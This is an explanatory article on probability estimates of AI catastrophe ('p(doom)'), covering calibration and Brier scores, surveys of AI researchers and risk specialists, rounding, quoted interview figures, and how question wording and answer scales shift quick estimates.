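# Quick Estimates of AI Catastrophe Risk and How Well Calibrated They Can Be

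## Probability estimates, calibration and the time forecasters take

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is the probability, usually given as a percentage, that a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. Researchers survey scientists for these estimates, journalists ask company heads for them, and participants in forecasting tournaments work on them for months. The slang term for such an estimate is p(doom), where p stands for probability. The term spread beyond specialists in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Published estimates range from well under 1% to more than 95%, and many took only seconds or minutes to produce.

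An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a subjective probability, which records how strongly one person believes something, given what that person knows. An insurer can calculate a frequency by counting house fires, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. Someone who says "10%" should be equally happy with a ticket that pays out if the event happens and a ticket that pays the same amount if the one red ball is drawn from a bag of ten. For extinction the comparison is only hypothetical, because nobody could collect. Two well-informed people can give different numbers without either making a logical error, but each person's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they fit together. For example, anyone who gives 10% to human extinction must give at least 10% to "extinction or permanent loss of control", because the second statement is true whenever the first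 is.

### Which catastrophe

People use "catastrophe" for at least three different events. Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control over their future and never regain it, though billions may go on living. Mass death means that a large share of humanity dies, though the survivors may rebuild. The probabilities of these events need not be equal, because disempowerment could happen without any deaths, and the survivors of mass death could still control their future.

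Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, rated a "catastrophe" three to nine times as likely as extinction. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Ezra Karger, research director of the institute that ran the tournament, gave the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts gave a 20% chance to such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, and 6% to extinction. Superforecasters, people chosen for an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave 9% and 1%.

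Surveys often combine two events in one question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also quotes the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The 5% is not directly comparable with these figures because it also covers disempowerment and has no end date.

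The period a forecast covers can matter as much as the event. In a later project that Karger describes, a group worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. The organisers also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including extinction and any AI-caused loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. On that question the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, which suggests that much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

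Some questions also contain an assumption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to suppose that someone will build "high-level machine intelligence" and asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers are conditional probabilities, and multiplying them by the chance that the machines arrive gives unconditional ones. For example, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% given their arrival, and the chance that they arrive by some date is 50%, then the chance of catastrophe from machines that arrive by that date is 5%, so quoting the 10% without the condition doubles the estimate.

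Spoken estimates are even less precise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put 10–25% on the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both remarks as evidence that leading figures take the danger seriously. They are good evidence for that claim, but too vague to support a more exact one. Amodei's words would cover a pandemic that killed a billion people, and might also cover a permanent dictatorship in which nobody died. With outcomes described this loosely, nobody can tell whether he and Bengio disagree.

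Estimates still differ when questions are carefully worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of an audience at Harvard University, which adapted Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% bracket, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. The audience had chosen to attend, the poll offered brackets instead of a blank for a number and added a phrase to the question, and it took place two years later. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Still, 5% and 50% cannot both be a good reading of the evidence, and finding out which is further off requires a way to check forecasts against what happens.

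### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to fault. If someone gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been sound. Forecasts are easier to judge over a long run, which can be checked for two separate things.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A person can have one without the other, and *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) treats them as distinct properties of a forecaster.

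Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which forecasters state probabilities more extreme than their record justifies. For example, events they give a 90% chance might happen only 70% of the time, and events they give a 10% chance might happen 25% of the time. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, list overconfidence among the known weaknesses of intuitive probability judgments, along with neglect of base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened in the past). A forecaster who says 0.01% can be just as overconfident as one who says 99%, though in arguments about AI people tend to accuse whoever gives a high number.

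The usual way to put accuracy into one figure is the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. In its two-outcome form one adds up the squared errors for "it happens" and "it doesn't". Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − y))² = 2(p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if the event happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. Complete certainty scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. Some authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure, so readers need to check the scale before comparing scores from different papers.

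The squaring encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose a person believes the probability is q but announces p. Their expected score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so the person gets the best expected score by announcing q rather than exaggerating or being overly cautious. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

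Mellers and colleagues followed 743 volunteers who forecast political and economic events over two years, on up to 199 questions each. Their average score was 0.30. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. That is slightly above 0.5 because some questions had more than two answers.

The Brier score is poor at distinguishing between forecasts of rare events. The tournament's median forecast for AI-caused extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, nearly an eightfold difference. If the event does not happen, those forecasts score 0.0018 and 0.00003, which differ by less than two thousandths of a point.

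### Splitting the score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score over many forecasts breaks into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. For group k, let Pₖ be that probability, nₖ the number of forecasts in the group and fₖ the share of its events that happened. Let N be the total number of forecasts and f the overall share of events that happened. In the two-outcome form:

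Average Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + uncertainty term

- Calibration term: 2 × the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- Discrimination term: 2 × the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- Uncertainty term: 2 × f(1 − f)

The calibration term measures miscalibration. It is zero when every stated probability equals the frequency in its group, and it grows with the mismatch. The discrimination term is large when the groups differ a lot in how often their events happen, and it is subtracted because more discrimination is better. The uncertainty term is the score of Merkle and Hartman's "base rate judge", a forecaster who knows the overall frequency and states it for every question. This term depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. It is largest when the events happen half the time, which leaves the most room for skill.

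A forecaster can do much better on calibration than on discrimination, or the reverse. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Anna | 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Ben | 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Ben | 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

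Anna's calibration is perfect, so her calibration term is 0. But her two groups lie close to the overall rate of 30%, so her discrimination term is only 0.02. With an uncertainty term of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, her average score is 0.40, hardly better than the 0.42 she would have got by saying "30%" a hundred times. Ben is overconfident at both ends, which adds 0.035 to his score. But he is much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which subtracts 0.12. His score is 0.335, much better than Anna's.

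Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if 30 of them happen.

The method needs many forecasts in each group, since the frequency among three events can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. Analysts usually round forecasts into bands to make the groups larger, but the size of the bands affects the result. In mixed sets of questions, the calibration and discrimination terms also depend on how each question is worded. For example, the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied included a question on whether Bashar al-Assad would remain President of Syria through January 2012. If the question had been whether he would leave office, every "yes" would have become a "no". The total score would be unchanged, but the base rate across the whole set would shift,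 which would change the calibration and discrimination terms. Merkle and Hartman wrote their paper to address this problem, and they propose averaging over many ways of labelling the answers.

### From seconds to months

Elicitation is the procedure researchers use to get a probability from someone, including the wording of the question, the answer scale and the time allowed. The time varies enormously. A podcast guest has a few seconds to answer. Grace and colleagues paid their respondents $50 each and estimated that they took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, which covered many topics besides extinction. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe, questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until the questions closed. Someone could leave a question open for months and think about it for only five minutes, so hours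 of work are a better measure of effort. In the later project on AI risk, Karger puts those at perhaps 50 to 100 per person, about 200 to 400 times the median for the survey by Grace and colleagues.

A quick estimate is a probability that someone gives within seconds or minutes of reading the question, without research. A considered estimate comes after research, written reasons and at least one chance to revise. These definitions describe the procedure, not what the person already knew, so a specialist who has worried about AI for ten years may give a quick estimate by recalling a conclusion that took months to reach. Response time alone is therefore a poor guide to how much thought is behind an estimate. Such long prior thought was probably not typical of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, since only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts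 of smarter-than-human machines.

The Brier score can, in principle, measure how much accuracy people lose by answering fast. Researchers would have people answer a set of questions immediately and again after research, wait for the outcomes, and subtract one average score from the other. Splitting both scores into calibration and discrimination would show which of them haste makes worse. An analyst with a long enough record can correct poor calibration afterwards by replacing each stated probability with how often events given that probability have happened in the past. This correction can't restore lost discrimination, because the forecaster never distinguished between the more and less likely events. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to score, so researchers would have to measure the loss on other questions and then argue that the result also applies to AI catastrophe.

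## How surveys and interviews collect estimates in minutes

Even a ten-second answer involves several mental steps, and haste can cut some of them short. Survey researchers usually describe these steps with a four-stage model from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000) by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. Respondents have to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment from what they recall, and turn that judgment into an answer of the required kind. In the last stage, they may round the answer or adjust it because of how it will look to whoever hears it.

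All four stages are hard when the question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction. To understand the question, respondents must decide what counts as the cause, such as whether AI would be responsible if two governments fought a nuclear war over computer chips. They may then recall a technical argument, a colleague's opinion or a film. With no past cases to count, they have to weigh arguments, perhaps by splitting the event into parts and estimating each one. Their judgment is often no more definite than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". They then have to turn that into a number, and 1%, 5% and 10% would all fit.

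Hurried respondents still have to read the question and give a number, so they cut back most on recall and judgment. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls this satisficing. In its mild form, people do every step carelessly, and in its strong form, they skip recall and judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable. People can easily find a reasonable-looking probability of AI extinction because many well-known people have published their estimates. Someone who picks 10% this way gives the same answer as a specialist who reached 10% earlier and is recalling it.

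### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The 5% median that Grace and colleagues reported came from the October 2023 survey. They looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and sent invitations to 18,459 working addresses. Of the people invited, 2,778 (15%) answered.

The organisers had first tried the survey on two small groups, offering people in one group $50 and those in the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50. They also described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, so researchers worried about risk had no special reason to open it.

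Nearly all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. In one they supposed that high-level machine intelligence exists and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean 9%. The other question came at the end of the survey, and each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random. Every version began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The versions differed in the cause and the period:

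| Cause in the question | Period | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none stated | 1,321 | 5% | about 16% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none stated | 661 | 10% | about 19% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | about 14% | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Newspapers can therefore correctly report the same answers as "5%" or "one in seven". The median is the middle respondent's answer, while the mean gives every answer equal weight, so a few answers of 90% can raise it a lot.

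Nobody has published how long people spent on the extinction question, but it can be roughly estimated. The survey's questions on AI milestones, such as when a machine will be able to fold laundry, drew 17,793 responses from 2,752 people before the authors removed incoherent and incomplete ones. That is about 6.5 questions per person, each requiring three numbers, for a total of about 19 numbers. The five outcomes and the extinction question bring the total to about 25. If respondents did nothing else in the estimated 16 minutes, they had an average of 38 seconds per number.

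About half of the respondents also rated eleven worrying scenarios, and about a quarter rated eleven possible traits of future AI systems. Those ratings add an average of eight answers per person, which cuts the time to 29 seconds per answer. Respondents may have spent longer on the extinction question. Dividing the 16 minutes by the number of questions instead of the number of numerical answers, and leaving out the ratings, gives just under two minutes per question. A typical respondent therefore probably had between half a minute and two minutes to read the question, think and answer.

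With a 15% response rate, worried people could be over-represented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace defends the survey's method but concedes that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part. But they can hardly make up more than a tenth of respondents, the share who had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also looked separately at people who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, and their median estimate was also 5%.

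That is good evidence that the 5% did not come from committed worriers. It is less reassuring about how respondents arrived at that figure. People who had barely considered the subject had about a minute to form a judgment, yet their median matched that of the whole sample. (Means and other measures do vary with prior thought.) AI Impacts calls the numbers "rough estimates" that call for more dedicated analysis. Grace argues that they are still useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The difference between 5% and 10% hardly matters for that purpose.

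AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results do not seem to have been published as of early December 2026, so the 2023 answers are still the latest published in the series. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

### Polls of people who work on AI risk

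People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 of them at six organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 44 replied. MIRI's researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. The first question asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

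Bensinger's outcome is much broader than extinction, and respondents interpreted it differently. One pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible, and compromised between that reading and outright disaster. Another answered 50% to the question about what deployers intended, but said the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. The first stage of answering, understanding the question, thus changed the number more than threefold. Many respondents also volunteered that their probabilities were unstable or might change with more time.

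The mix of employers also had a large effect on the average. On the question about deployers' intentions, respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80% and those from OpenAI 21%, and five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Another poll from the same year went to an overlapping set of organisations and drew 75 replies, but only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Its median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and its mean 23%. MIRI's staff don't explain the whole difference, because Bensinger's mean would still have been 28% without them and without the people who named no employer. The two polls also asked about different outcomes, and the second offered a menu of percentages where Bensinger left a blank to fill in.

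The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's future. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median among AI researchers in 2023, though the summit question differed by covering all causes and setting an end date.

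These attendees had thought about the subject for far longer than most AI researchers, but they still disagreed about what the question meant, in ways that a single percentage doesn't show. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were around. Another wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. A third put extinction below 10% but gave a significant chance to disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

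These polls selected their respondents differently. AI Impacts invited people because they had published AI research, whatever they thought about risk. Bensinger invited people because they worked on the risk, which few people do if they think the danger is negligible. The summit's organisers invited people from a similar population, and only some attendees agreed to share their answers. The higher estimates may still be right, since people may have joined the field because they had seen good arguments. But the summit's 25% can't be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general, nor the AI researchers' 5% as that of people who have studied the danger closely.

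### Round numbers

Most people give round numbers even when they can write any number. Bensinger published a dozen pairs of answers alongside people's comments. Seventeen of these 24 numbers are multiples of 5%, compared with the five or so we would expect if people had no preference among whole percentages. At four points on his chart, two or three people had given the same pair of answers. The numbers that aren't round, such as 1.9% and 68%, may have been calculated. The person who wrote 1.9% also mentioned a 94% chance that humans build human-level AI, which suggests that they multiplied probabilities.

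Well-known people also round their estimates. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed several of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland 35%, while Holden Karnofsky gave 50% on a somewhat related question. The list is short, but it fits a common habit of using single percentage points near zero and steps of five or ten further up.

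Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. A person who rounds to the nearest 5% will write "5%" for any belief between 2.5% and 7.5%, a threefold range. Their "50%" covers 47.5% to 52.5%, a range whose top is only about a tenth higher than its bottom. Someone who rounds this way and believes the probability is 1% has to choose between zero, which sounds like certainty, and 5%, which is five times too high. AI Impacts also considers a worse possibility, that people unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Testing that requires changing the question or the answer scale.

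Rounding also makes the median sensitive to small differences in answers. In the 2023 survey, one group's median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", and another group's was 10% for the same outcome from "human inability to control" AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability should be the lower of the two, and part of the reversal may be a framing effect. But the doubling exaggerates the difference between the groups' answers, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave 10% or more. Because so many people answered exactly 5% or 10%, a difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

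Conversely, opinion can shift while the median stays the same, so an unchanged median is weak evidence that researchers' opinions have been stable. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. In 2023 about a fifth of respondents, including the middle one, gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%, presumably 5% itself in most cases.

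Round numbers can still be useful. A person torn between 5% and 20% tells the listener more with "about 10%" than with "11.3%". But it is a mistake to compare two round numbers as though the gap between them had been measured.

### Numbers given in conversation

Interview questions have no fixed wording. The host makes up a question, the guest interprets it on the spot, and people may quote the reply for years. Guests also have a reason to adjust their answers to the audience. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In one, Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he put the existential threat at "more than 50%". The remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since only the 10%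 has a time limit. But the 10% is also a figure he thought reasonable to give governments, so a listener can't tell how much of the gap is due to timing and how much to the audience.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described the weaknesses of his own numbers unusually fully. He had quoted a few figures on a podcast, saw people misread them, and in 2023 wrote a post to set out what he believed. Astral Codex Ten had listed him at 10–20% that March. His post gave several probabilities, any of which could pass for his p(doom):

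- 22% that AI takes over, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years

Christiano's largest estimate is more than twice his smallest. He wrote them all at one sitting, so the difference comes entirely from which outcome each one covers. One reader commented that he had thought Christiano's number was nearer 20% than 50%, a mistake that anyone who had heard only the takeover estimate would have made.

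Christiano added that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He told readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", meaning that not even the first digit is reliable. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he advised against deferring even to that. He gave the numbers to communicate his beliefs and did not claim to have a calibrated model that produced them.

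Swings like these are noise, variation with no consistent direction. They have little effect on a survey of thousands, because one respondent's gloomy day roughly cancels out another's cheerful one, but they can distort an estimate quoted from a single person. One reader of the post suggested that Christiano report his average over many days, or the range within which his answers usually fall. Hardly anyone who gives a p(doom) in public does either.

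In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, returned to the subject twice in about a week. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. He put no number on "high" in that sentence. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel then asked him how high the risk was over the next 6 to 12 months, and he answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

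That reply took seconds but drew on years of work, so the lack of time could have affected little except the final step of turning his judgment into a number. Christiano only chose between two orders of magnitude, 1% and 10%. Their midpoint, measured in ratios, is about 3%, so someone who believed 5% or 15% could have given the same answer. The news report *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his words accurately, but its headline turns the comparison into a point estimate, so readers who saw the number there would think he had been more exact than he was.

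It is also hard to say whether Christiano had become more worried since 2023, because the 22% had no fixed end date and the newer remark covers a single year. If his total had stayed at 22%, nearly half of it would fall within the next twelve months, so he had probably raised the total, brought the danger forward, or both. In the interview, he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year. Dividing the 10% by this one-third is not a reliable way to estimate the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists (it gives 30%), because the one-third applies if developers do not slow down, while the 10% includes the possibility that they do.

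Christiano told Patel only that the risk was "significantly more than" 10% if developers press ahead without serious precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, condensed Christiano's message to a 50% chance that things end disastrously if the industry goes as fast as it can. Within two weeks, Christiano's view had reached the public as "high", as "about 10%" and as 50%. Each version had its own time span or condition, which people can easily leave out when they repeat the number.

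## How question wording and answer scale change a quick estimate

The largest wording effect on record comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by consulting specialists.

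The researchers then gave the same people a new form that listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The overall estimate had shrunk 750,000-fold and the AI estimate 600,000-fold, though none of the examples involved AI. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

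The comparison between AI and other dangers hardly changed between the two forms. The median estimate for AI was two fifths of the median for total risk on the percentage form and half of it on the odds form. A ratio of medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that people had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other threats and very little idea of how large the total risk is.

### Anchors, scales and zeros

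The new form changed several things at once, and any of them could have caused the drop. The examples may have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards numbers people had just seen. To check this, the institute gave people a list without the lowest examples. Several of them chose the lowest probability left, so their answer depended on where the researchers ended the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

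The answer scale could also affect estimates when the question gives no examples. People mostly see odds like "one in a million" in discussions of lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages in discussions of elections and rain, where the numbers usually run from about 5 to 95. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is "possible, but very unlikely" may pick a low number from the range they associate with the format. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant zero, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

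Tiny percentages are also awkward to write. One in 30 million is 0.0000033%, and few people would type that into a survey. But this can't be the whole explanation, because respondents did write small percentages for near dates. In the institute's data, the public's median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, so it rose a thousandfold between the first two dates and only doubled after that. Respondents may have used tiny percentages to mean "no" and switched to whole numbers once they thought extinction was possible.

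Testing the effects of the scale and the examples separately would take four forms instead of two: percentages with and without rare examples, and odds with and without them. Readers of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed much the same experiment. One suggested a percentage form that gives the lightning risk as 0.0003%, and an odds form with only fairly common examples, such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100). One reader expected the examples to matter most, and another expected the format to.

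An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the new form lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters.

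### Whether 5% means 5%

The AI researchers' median of 5% also came from a percentage question, so the same doubt applies to it. Katja Grace responds to that doubt in the AI Impacts FAQ.

She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She would not be surprised if many of the zeros and ones in her survey stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not move the median. The public survey doesn't refute her, even though a group with a median of 5% later gave a median of 1 in 15 million, because two medians can't show who changed their answers. Up to half of the respondents could have written less than 5% the first time. If they all switched to tiny odds, only a few others had to do the same for the median to fall that far. Researchers would have to compare each person's two answers to settle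 this.

Grace also asks what higher answers would mean if 5% stood for less than 1%. Would 10% stand for less than 2%, and what would 50% stand for? On the question about "future AI advances", 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If they meant it, but everyone who wrote 5% meant something minuscule, hardly any AI researchers would put the risk between 1% and 10%, which would be strange. This is a good argument that many researchers see a substantial risk, but it is weaker support for the exact median. The middle respondent falls just below that 47%, among those who wrote about 5%, so the median depends on what that group meant.

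She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, which is a good reason not to apply the factor of 600,000 to anyone else. But sampling error doesn't explain a shift that large among hundreds of people, and the results from the shortened list showed that some respondents take their number directly from the answers on the form.

Grace adds that even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable, and a rough check supports her. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million per 78 years (the time from 2022 to 2100), humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about one million. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they have also built nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see why they should last a thousand times as long. Asking for odds therefore probably made people's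 answers too low, at least for extinction from all causes, though asking for percentages may still have made them too high.

Finally, Grace argues that if seeing examples of rare events changed people's minds, those who had thought longest about AI risk should have ended up with very low estimates. In her survey, the respondents who had thought most about how such machines would affect society gave estimates as high as everyone else's or slightly higher. This is her weakest argument, because people who worry about a subject tend to think about it more, and someone can read about AI for years without comparing its dangers with those of lightning.

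### Better ways to ask about small chances

People have trouble with tiny probabilities in general. Writing for the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (the tournament), Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but overrate its probability once they are asked to think about it. Answering a survey about extinction requires thinking about such an event, so the question alone may inflate the answer. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a related pattern in which people tend to overestimate the probabilities of rare events, yet give those events too little weight when they make repeated choices.

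Switching between formats introduces further errors. Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, ran five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. They found biases in how people perceived the quantities, responded and converted between formats. A respondent who thinks in odds but has to write a percentage can therefore give the wrong number even with a clear opinion about AI.

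Researchers can test which format works best by asking about risks with known answers. Karger demonstrated this by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate more than tenfold to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 he gave as the answer. But lightning is a helpful comparison for stings because both are rare outdoor accidents, and nothing on the institute's list is as similar to extinction by AI.

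In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on such questions at the institute. Karger said early data from a few hundred people showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate small probabilities than others, but he did not know whether this would hold up. He also said nobody yet knew whether off-the-cuff answers to such questions were better or worse than careful ones.

Morris describes a simpler method, in which people only say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning. One reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested that people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He would also show them what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk.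 A short survey could include such checks.

Practised forecasters may need less help. Jeffrey Friedman, Barbara Mellers and colleagues rounded several hundred thousand geopolitical forecasts to coarser scales and measured how much less accurate they became. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from finer numbers were especially large for very rare events, so small differences near zero can be informative. But this applies to events with probabilities of perhaps 1% or 2%. Checking whether forecasters can tell one in a million from one in ten million would take millions of questions.

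The definition of the outcome can also distort estimates of small probabilities. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. Another reader of Morris's post, Vasco Grilo, suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors. He proposed also asking about several intermediate levels of loss so that forecasters would notice the difference.

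### Tasks, occupations and dates

Framing effects among AI researchers are milder, but still large enough to change a survey's headline figure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Yet the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it was not peculiar to the 2023 sample.

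Grace and colleagues don't know the cause and point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well make full automation seem further away.

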